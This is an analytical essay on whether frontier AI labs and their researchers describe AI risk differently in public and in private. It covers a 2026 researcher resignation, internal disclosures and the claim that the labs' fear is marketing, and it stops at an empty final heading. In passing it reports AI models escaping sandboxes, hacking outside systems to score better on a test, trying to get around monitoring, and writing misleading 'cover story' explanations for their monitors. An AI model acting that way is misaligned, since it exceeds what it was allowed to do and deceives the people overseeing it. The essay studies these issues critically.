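# Should AI Labs and Researchers Say the Same Things About Risk in Public and in Private?

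## What it means to say different things in public and in private

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their executives and researchers discuss the dangers of AI with colleagues, investors, journalists, officials and outside testers, and they word things differently for different audiences. This is often harmless, but not when it misleads a listener about how dangerous the speaker thinks the technology is. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, made this complaint. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice their fear privately, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

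California's law SB 53 defines these companies more exactly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a frontier developer is one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, and a large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The settings

Statements about risk reach people through at least six channels, and the pressure to be accurate differs a good deal between them.

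| Setting | Who hears it | What holds the speaker to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and interviews | Anyone | Mostly reputation |
| Testimony to a legislature | Lawmakers, then anyone | Penalties for knowing falsehood, and follow-up questions |
| Stock market filings | Investors, then anyone | Securities law |
| Risk reports (a developer's written assessments of the dangers of its models) | Anyone, often with passages removed | In California, a ban on misleading statements |
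| Closed briefings | Officials or outside testers | The listeners' own expertise |
| Internal messages | Colleagues | Very little, until a court or a leak brings them out |

Companies don't necessarily speak frankly about risk just because they can be held legally liable for what they say. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of the annual reports that US companies file for investors, found that companies that mention AI risk typically describe it in general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for instance, warned that there could be "no assurance" that AI would benefit its business, a warning almost any company could give.

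### One researcher, three listeners

Ruth, an invented safety researcher, tells colleagues over lunch that she puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at "15% within ten years". In the field's slang, a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster is their *p(doom)*. That afternoon she tells a reporter that there are "serious risks that we work on". The next day she gives a regulator the results of her lab's safety tests.

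The lunch and the interview differ by an *emphasis gap*, meaning that the wording, tone and prominence change but the statements don't contradict each other. Someone who believes 15% would indeed call the risks serious, but readers cannot infer the number from the adjective. Sherman Kent learned this while serving on the board responsible for the CIA's national estimates, as he describes in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the board told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department's head of policy planning had read the phrase as something much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members what they had meant by the words they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

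Kent later drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. Ruth's 15% falls in a gap between "almost certainly not" (roughly 2 to 12%) and "probably not" (20 to 40%). Kent met so much indifference and opposition that he stopped trying to get his colleagues to agree on a strict vocabulary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the others.

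One newspaper reader may take "serious risks" to mean one chance in a thousand, and another may take it to mean one in three. Ruth was only being vague if she was talking the way people usually talk to reporters, but she misled readers if she chose the phrase because it would let them assume a low probability. An outsider cannot tell which she did from the quotation alone.

A *belief gap* exists when a public statement implies a different view of the risk from the one the speaker holds or states privately. Suppose the reporter asks Ruth outright whether AI could kill everyone, and she replies that she sees no chance of it. That is a lie on the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* breaks into four conditions: she makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe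 it.

A belief gap can arise without a lie, though. Suppose Ruth answers the same blunt question with "there are serious risks that we work on". This is true, but many readers will conclude that she thinks the lab has them under control. American securities lawyers would call this a half-truth. In a 2024 decision, as the legal news site SCOTUSblog explains, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. A child who eats a whole cake commits a pure omission if he keeps quiet about it, and tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert. Whether Ruth's sentence is a matter of emphasis or a belief gap therefore depends on the question she was answering.

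A lab leaves a *detail gap* when it gives everyone the same conclusion but shows only some listeners the evidence behind it. For example, it might announce that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, and show the regulator the test questions, the scores and the prompts that almost worked. This misleads nobody as long as the scores support the announcement, and publishing the prompts could help an attacker. But if the scores fall on both sides of the threshold for dangerous help, the announcement gives the public a false picture, even though the regulator has seen the scores.

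California law allows AI developers to give less detail in public than in private, within limits. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on disclosure, lets a developer cut passages from the documents it must publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the cuts as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A large developer must also regularly send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, but the section does not require it to publish those summaries. The section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

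The regulator's privileged access is a case of *selective disclosure*, which means giving important information to a chosen audience before or instead of the public. The term also covers less respectable cases, such as tipping off a favoured investor.

The regulator has far more data than anyone at the lunch table, but she still does not know Ruth's 15% estimate, because tests of present models do not include a forecast about later ones. If the results are clean and Ruth lets the regulator take them as her opinion, Ruth has misled her.

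### Differences of timing and role

Sometimes the public gets the same information as a lab, but later. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. During those months, outsiders knew less than the company did. These delays may get longer. Of the 20 researchers in that study who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research inside the company, and only a fifth expected public release.

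A delay in disclosure matters when someone outside the company has to make a decision in the meantime, or when the company keeps talking as though the undisclosed event had not happened. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superintelligence, accuse OpenAI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* of disclosing both late and incompletely. By their account, AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May 2026 and hacking other companies in July. They say OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that things were much worse. Their opposition to OpenAI's work may bias their account, but the pattern they allege is useful, because it shows how a company can end a delay by disclosing an event and still leave out important details.

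Public and private statements can also differ because people speak in different roles. Ruth's 15% is her own estimate, while her lab's risk report gives the company's view, which has to pass review by people who disagree with her. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) made this distinction when an Anthropic researcher published an extinction estimate, noting that the figure was personal and not a company forecast. Such a difference is honest if the statements are clearly labeled. But a label doesn't make it honest if the executives who sign a report calling the risk low would all privately give 15% for the same event over the same period.

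### Played down, played up, or left out

Ruth publicly understates the danger, but other people may overstate it. A founder who privately thinks a new model is unremarkable may tell investors that it is frighteningly powerful, because that makes it sound valuable.

Some evidence suggests that public debate as a whole exaggerates researchers' fears. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked for their single greatest worry, about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 5% for hype. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast these answers with a public debate in which a few powerful voices stress extreme promises and threats.

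The result is weaker evidence about sincerity than it may seem, because asking researchers for their top worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that survey's framing, but one person could truthfully answer "5%" in that survey and "misinformation" in the 2024 one. In addition, 77% of the 2024 respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence about the labs. And the loudest voices may differ from the rest of the field while still saying what they believe.

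Silence is even harder to classify. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's largest companies, estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks, and found that companies rarely mention misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Most of these companies are not frontier developers, and the figures do not show whether a silent company's board is privately worried or has never considered the risks.

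A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements rewards keeping quiet, since a company that avoids a subject can't mislead anyone about it. The worry seems fair for interviews and blog posts, but less so for formal documents, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

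### Statements that only seem to clash

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Maxwell reports that he also considers the risk from existing models low. The two judgements are consistent because the first concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which does not yet exist, and the second concerns today's systems.

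Suppose Ruth thinks that AI carries a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction for the next five years, and that much stronger systems will then raise it to 3% a year for the following five. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.999^5 × 0.97^5, or about 0.854, which leaves a risk of roughly 15%, nearly all of it from systems that nobody has built yet. Ruth can tell a reporter that current models pose little danger, tell her colleagues that the ten-year risk is about 15%, and believe both. She misleads the reporter only if he asked about AI in general and she answered about current models without saying so.

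The meaning of a risk estimate depends as much on the event it describes as on the date. "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. P(doom) has no fixed meaning. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Other people's figures assume that superintelligence arrives, and a reader who overlooks that condition will overstate how alarmed those people are.

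A person's own estimate of a risk can also differ from the one she reaches after taking account of other people's opinions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would advise governments of a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and elsewhere that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%. Hinton has given both kinds of figure in public, describing the higher one as his independent impression and 10 to 20% as his view after considering everything, so these are not one number for officials and another for friends. Before calling two figures a belief gap, one has to check that they concern the same event, period, conditions and kind of judgement.

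### Why anyone believes a statement about risk

Most of what labs say publicly about danger is *cheap talk*, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind no one, so listeners believe them only if the speaker has reason to be truthful. Careful and careless labs alike will announce that they take safety seriously. Cheap talk can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing, and game theorists have modeled when it does. Ruth's colleagues, for example, believe her 15% partly because she gains nothing by fooling them.

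A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that someone would be unlikely to make unless they held the belief they stated. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would vest, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right.

*Preference falsification* means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or professional pressure. Similar pressure can make private remarks insincere. A colleague of Ruth's who thinks p(doom) is 1% may say 10% at lunch because a lower number would make him look unserious, so the figure he gives a stranger could be more honest. Some critics regard p(doom) mainly as a way to show that one belongs to the group that worries about AI risk.

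A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose all 200 researchers at a lab put the risk at 15%, but each thinks that few others do. If someone told each of them privately that the others agree, they would all know it, but none would know whether the others had been told. An announcement at a staff meeting would tell them all and let them see that everyone else had heard it too. People who would not object alone may then object together.

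### How gaps come to light, and which ones do not

Outsiders rarely get to compare a lab's public and private statements directly. An employee may leak messages, or resign and describe what colleagues say in private. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. An outside auditor may read the unredacted version of a risk report and say whether the published version represents it fairly. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law also protects whistleblowers who take evidence of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

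All of these except the audit share a *selection problem*. Nobody leaks an internal message that matches the press release, because it isn't news, so a lab whose people say the same things everywhere leaves almost no evidence of it. Suppose a lab holds 1,000 internal documents about risk, and 50 of them conflict with its public statements. If leakers and reporters reveal half of the conflicting documents and 1% of the others, the public sees about 35 documents. About 70% of those conflict with the lab's public statements, compared with 5% of the full set.

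Resignations are similarly misleading evidence, because the people who leave in protest tend to be the most alarmed. It is just as easy to wrongly conclude that a lab is consistent because nothing has leaked, when it may instead have loyal staff and good lawyers. An auditor can judge more reliably, provided that she, rather than the company, chooses which documents she reads.

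## What AI labs and their staff have said in each setting

### Jacob Coxon's charge

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his posts at length. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was marketing. In the same thread, he complained that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

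Read literally, this describes an emphasis gap, since a person can choose sober words for a reporter without contradicting what she tells her colleagues. It would be a belief gap if the sober words led reporters to think she saw little danger. We can't tell from Coxon's posts which it was, because he neither named the executives nor quoted what they said in either setting. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples. She also quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who objected that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing new about their practices.

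Coxon's accusation was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The Next Web pointed out that he called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure on it, not fake. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners later. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, while the political scientist Ian Bremmer put it at six weeks in a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Still, he had spent about three years at the two companies combined, long enough to learn how colleagues talk.

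Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), answered within an hour and a half, judging by the timestamps on the posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on track to find one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors, rather than about current models.

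Hubinger's reply strongly supports Coxon's claim that the fear is real. It supports the claim about the press less strongly, because Hubinger wrote about what people at Anthropic believe, not how its executives speak to reporters.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote, speaking for himself and not the company, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people who most often speak for the labs are also the most worried, and any softening in their interviews hides more concern than it would for junior staff. But Marks gave no figures. If the pattern is real, it may be because senior people know more about unreleased models, or because they joined early, when Anthropic, founded by people who had left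 OpenAI, mainly attracted those who were already worried.

Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction, but he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Zeteo collected these posts because they were alarming, so they are weak evidence of how many of the labs' employees would agree.

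paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post, adopts the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the replies as a preference cascade. In such a cascade, people have kept an unpopular view to themselves, and each one who speaks up makes it easier for the next. The speed of the replies fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one in which staff had been saying such things for years and suddenly had a large audience. To tell the two apart, one would have to know whether these particular people had previously held back.

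Neither company replied immediately, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic later told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the benefits and the "unprecedented risks" of AI. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, since a company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still have no plan for superintelligence. But there is quite a large gap in emphasis, because a person who read only the spokesperson's reply would not have learned that Anthropic's head of alignment science thinks the plan is missing.

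### What the leaders had already said in public

By late 2024, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly said AI could lead to extinction, according to Obsolete's article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The blog post *On AI Doom* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called himself an optimist for putting the chance of a "really, really bad outcome" at only 25%. In November 2025, Fortune described his long-term worry as an existential threat, in which AI becomes too autonomous and locks people out of their own systems.

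But their tone has changed a good deal over the years. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". He was still angry about that label in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

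Obsolete suggests that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation pushed these founders towards more optimistic language, but acknowledges that they may have changed their minds. Distinguishing these explanations would require private statements from the same months as the public ones. The closest evidence is a message that an employee at a leading AI company sent to the article's author in about late 2023. The employee reported having discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and finding that the concern was usually genuine. If this is accurate, some founders were sounding more optimistic in public while still worried in private. However, it is one unnamed person's impression and doesn't identify the founders.

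By September 2026, public statements had become much more alarming. Axios noted that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned, days before Coxon resigned, that AI was rapidly entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. He warned that large groups of AI agents might escape human control and overrun the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

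The next day Amodei told CNN, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes a stronger remark from its interview with him, "For too long the industry lied". So within a week of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive was accusing his own industry of something worse than Coxon had. Because Amodei spoke after Coxon, these remarks are poor evidence of what he would have said without the resignation. Statements by OpenAI's leaders are better evidence because they came before Coxon's, and they suggest that the softening he described was already lessening.

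Coxon and Amodei still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon wrote that the situation might call for a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo concludes that their dispute was never about the danger, only about who should control the response. A lab can therefore close a belief gap completely while continuing to develop its models.

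A lab's public account of an event can also change. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after staff mistakenly left tests connected to the internet. It described these more as failures of operations than of alignment. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in September, after finding a fourth incident, the company emphasized the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. This would be a belief gap if the staff who wrote the July account already held the September view. If they learned more in between, they were correcting themselves. Only internal documents from July could show which happened. Experts outside the company also disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally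 been security failures.

### Two investigations with unnamed sources

Two investigations by Madison Mills of Axios draw on many more insiders than Coxon's thread, but she doesn't identify them. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources mentioned models that escaped sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), hijacked websites, created message boards and tried to get around monitoring.

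The public already knew about some serious incidents. In July hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. In the days before Mills's article, OpenAI and outside researchers had also disclosed that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Anthropic had published some rates of misbehavior in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the technical report that accompanies the model. Anthropic designed one test so that the model could finish the task only by escaping its sandbox, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

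A small published percentage and a large private count can describe much the same events. Mills's sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, or more. If a company runs 500,000 tests and its models misbehave in 4% of them, it has 20,000 incidents. The difference Mills reported is therefore mostly in the level of detail, and partly in timing, since many of the cases had not yet become public.

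Her total is also hard to interpret because it includes failed attempts and cases in which testers were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the events had caused no known real-world harm. Without a breakdown by severity, readers cannot tell whether the labs were withholding thousands of alarming events or a few dozen among many trivial ones.

OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards, and Altman conceded that the company's review had been slower than he would have liked. Privately, some people at OpenAI told Mills that the Hugging Face hack was a one-off, while other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that the labs could prevent all such behavior. A company whose staff disagree this much has no single private view for its public statements to match.

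The second investigation, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on November 24 and cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them.

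The labs and their staff also said much of this publicly. Mills noted that Altman had endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and that Hubinger had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The private information was mainly the details of what the unreleased models did and how widely the staff shared these fears. This is again a detail gap, unless the executives were privately much more or much less pessimistic than they sounded.

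Mills's sources and Marks seem to disagree on that point. Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority, but multiple employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Both could be right if executives worry a great deal about superintelligence but underestimate the problems with the models their companies are about to release. The two claims may also describe different people. Marks gave no numbers and Mills gave no names, so outsiders can't check.

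Sources may have good reasons to stay unnamed, such as keeping their jobs, and Mills's two dozen are much harder to dismiss than one. But "many employees" could mean a tenth of a research team or most of it. Worried people also have more reason than others to call a reporter, and a reader cannot tell whether the sources saw the tests or heard about them.

A third article showed how easily such reports can confuse one person's view with another's. On November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over whether people should eventually step aside and let AI make decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd to suggest" that he believed this, but explains that Axios had attributed the idea to some people inside Anthropic. Amodei's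 denial concerns his own opinion, so it doesn't show that the reporting about his staff was wrong. Mills's headline made this confusion likely by calling the idea Anthropic's vision.

In the same post, Amodei accused his competitors of insincerity in turn. He wrote that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

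### Older cases

Documents from OpenAI's earlier years allow a more direct comparison of public and private statements. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In January 2016, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder and an early funder, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

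This was a belief gap about OpenAI's plans, and risk was part of the reason for it. Sutskever worried that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough computing power could build an unsafe AI. OpenAI itself released the emails in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding mission, and chose ones that helped its defence. They show what a few founders told each other but not what the rest of the staff understood.

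Court filings from the lawsuit, unsealed in January 2026, included private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017. He wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been a lie if they switched to a for-profit form three months later. OpenAI responded that Musk had taken the notes out of context. The notes concern the company's legal form, not the danger of AI, so they are better evidence about its leaders' candor in general than about what they believed about risk.

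In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate powerful AI models. The following month Billy Perrigo of TIME reported on documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. They showed that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in September 2022, arguing that the draft AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk", the category with heavy legal duties. OpenAI said officials had asked for its comments.

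The contrast is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove that Altman misstated his beliefs about risk. GPT-3 was far weaker than the future systems he described to the senators, and one can want strict rules for those systems without wanting them for GPT-3. The documents do show that someone who heard only Altman's testimony would have had a misleading idea of how OpenAI was using its influence.

Evidence about OpenAI was scarce partly because of the agreements it asked departing employees to sign. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that these agreements barred them from criticizing the company for life, and even from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Piper then published company documents that gave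 OpenAI the power to take back equity and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

Because of the agreements, the silence of former OpenAI employees before mid-2024 is extremely weak evidence that they had no complaints, though the agreements don't show what anyone at the company believed about AI risk. Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and under the old terms he would have risked losing it. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

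Anthropic's best-known older case depends on two listeners' memories. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left him believing the company would release only second-best models, to avoid speeding up the AI race. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away with the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. Some employees have since said that holding back was never a formal commitment. With no written version of the promise, it is hard to say whether Amodei changed his mind, expressed himself loosely, or reassured two safety-minded listeners with something he did not mean.

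### The charge that the fear is marketing

Many critics believe instead that the labs sound more frightened than they are. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to cigarette companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies draw attention to dangers that may never arrive, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to manage the technology. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and that none of them observed it. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising its voluntary rules.

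Axios reports a related charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the risks to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals. This is somewhat plausible because the warnings grew louder in 2026 as both companies prepared to go public.

In late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Obsolete found that Musk was the only current head of a big technology company to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Several others had dismissed the idea. If talk of extinction were good for the whole industry, one would expect most of its leaders to join in.

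| Executive | Company | Year | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 2018 | The idea of an AI overlord that kills us all was overhyped |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 2023 | He was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 2023 | He had never worried about AI, which worked no differently from a microwave oven |

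These statements are strong evidence against an industry-wide plan to spread fear. They are weaker evidence against a strategy by two or three labs, because the companies sell different things. A firm whose main product is its most advanced model may gain if people think it is dangerously powerful, while Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, gains if nobody slows down. The divide has since shifted. According to The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, in September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft echoed Anthropic's call for a slowdown, and Zuckerberg subtly disagreed.

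Coxon's resignation is a better test of sincerity, though only of his own. He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds OpenAI equity, which complicates this slightly, but he would be unlikely to call OpenAI irresponsible if he were trying to raise its share price. Skeptics also found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. As paddo argues, this shows that he planned the publicity, which anyone leaving with a message might do.

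Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity coming through safely. He may well mean it, but nobody had offered him that trade, so his post is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's departure, which required a real sacrifice. We can't infer much from either man's sincerity about executives, who have far more to gain from a high valuation and have not given up that gain.

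To show that labs' public warnings are marketing, a critic would need evidence that a lab leader had privately said the danger is small. Most of the private remarks that have come out suggest the opposite. Sutskever worried about unsafe AI in his 2016 emails to Musk, years before OpenAI had a product to advertise, although Musk was a funder who shared the fear and may have liked to hear it. *Obsolete* reports, citing multiple sources, that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't much mind. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the danger, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

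## The case for saying the same thing to everyone

Almost three years before Coxon resigned, two founders of an AI safety start-up made a harsher version of his complaint, aimed mainly at people who were trying to make AI safe. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) described an argument they kept hearing from researchers, investors and politicians. According to this argument, stopping progress towards AGI (AI that can do almost any mental work a person can) would be best, but it won't happen, and asking for it would make the speaker look extreme. The speaker should therefore ask for something modest and keep quiet about the rest, without saying anything false. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends.

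Others have since extended the argument. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people in AI policy to say what they actually fear, and reported that doing so works. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) asked lab employees to say so publicly if they would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race.

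Their shared case rests on four premises:

1. The public bears the risk, so people who understand it owe the public their real view.
2. People who keep quiet for tactical reasons mislead the public about that view.
3. Each person's silence makes those who do speak look extreme.
4. Listeners respond better to plain conviction than advocates expect.

The first two premises imply that tactical silence is wrong, and the last two imply that it is a mistake even for someone who cares only about results. Leahy and Alfour hold both views. They say that someone who thinks honesty would raise the chance of doom should still be honest, but they also think honesty rarely raises it.

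### What experts owe the public

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the labs' warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger would want to know this because she could get off the plane. Nobody can opt out of the risk from AI, but people can vote and lobby, and they need the experts' estimates to do either sensibly.

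This is a good reason for candor from lab leaders, from safety researchers whose work reassures the public, and from experts who advise governments, but a weaker one for everyone else. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked in the essay's comment thread when he personally would have a duty to announce that he wanted AI progress to stop. He suggested he might need to be a prominent commentator, and complained that the essay didn't make this clear.

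It also matters which of their views researchers owe the public. In the same thread, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that people should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic, but he did not agree that they should call for a pause, because he doubted a generic pause would be good policy. He compared the situation to climate change, where he thought it had helped for scientists to confirm the danger and had hurt to press them to endorse shrinking the economy. But he added that he would "absolutely press" a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years.

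Hubinger is right that a belief about risk doesn't commit anyone to a policy. But a listener who hears only that an expert puts the risk at 10% may assume he thinks it is worth taking. If he would stop the whole enterprise given the chance, that is important information about how he sees the danger, and he can say so in one sentence while explaining why he opposes the proposed pause.

### Lying, misleading and keeping silent

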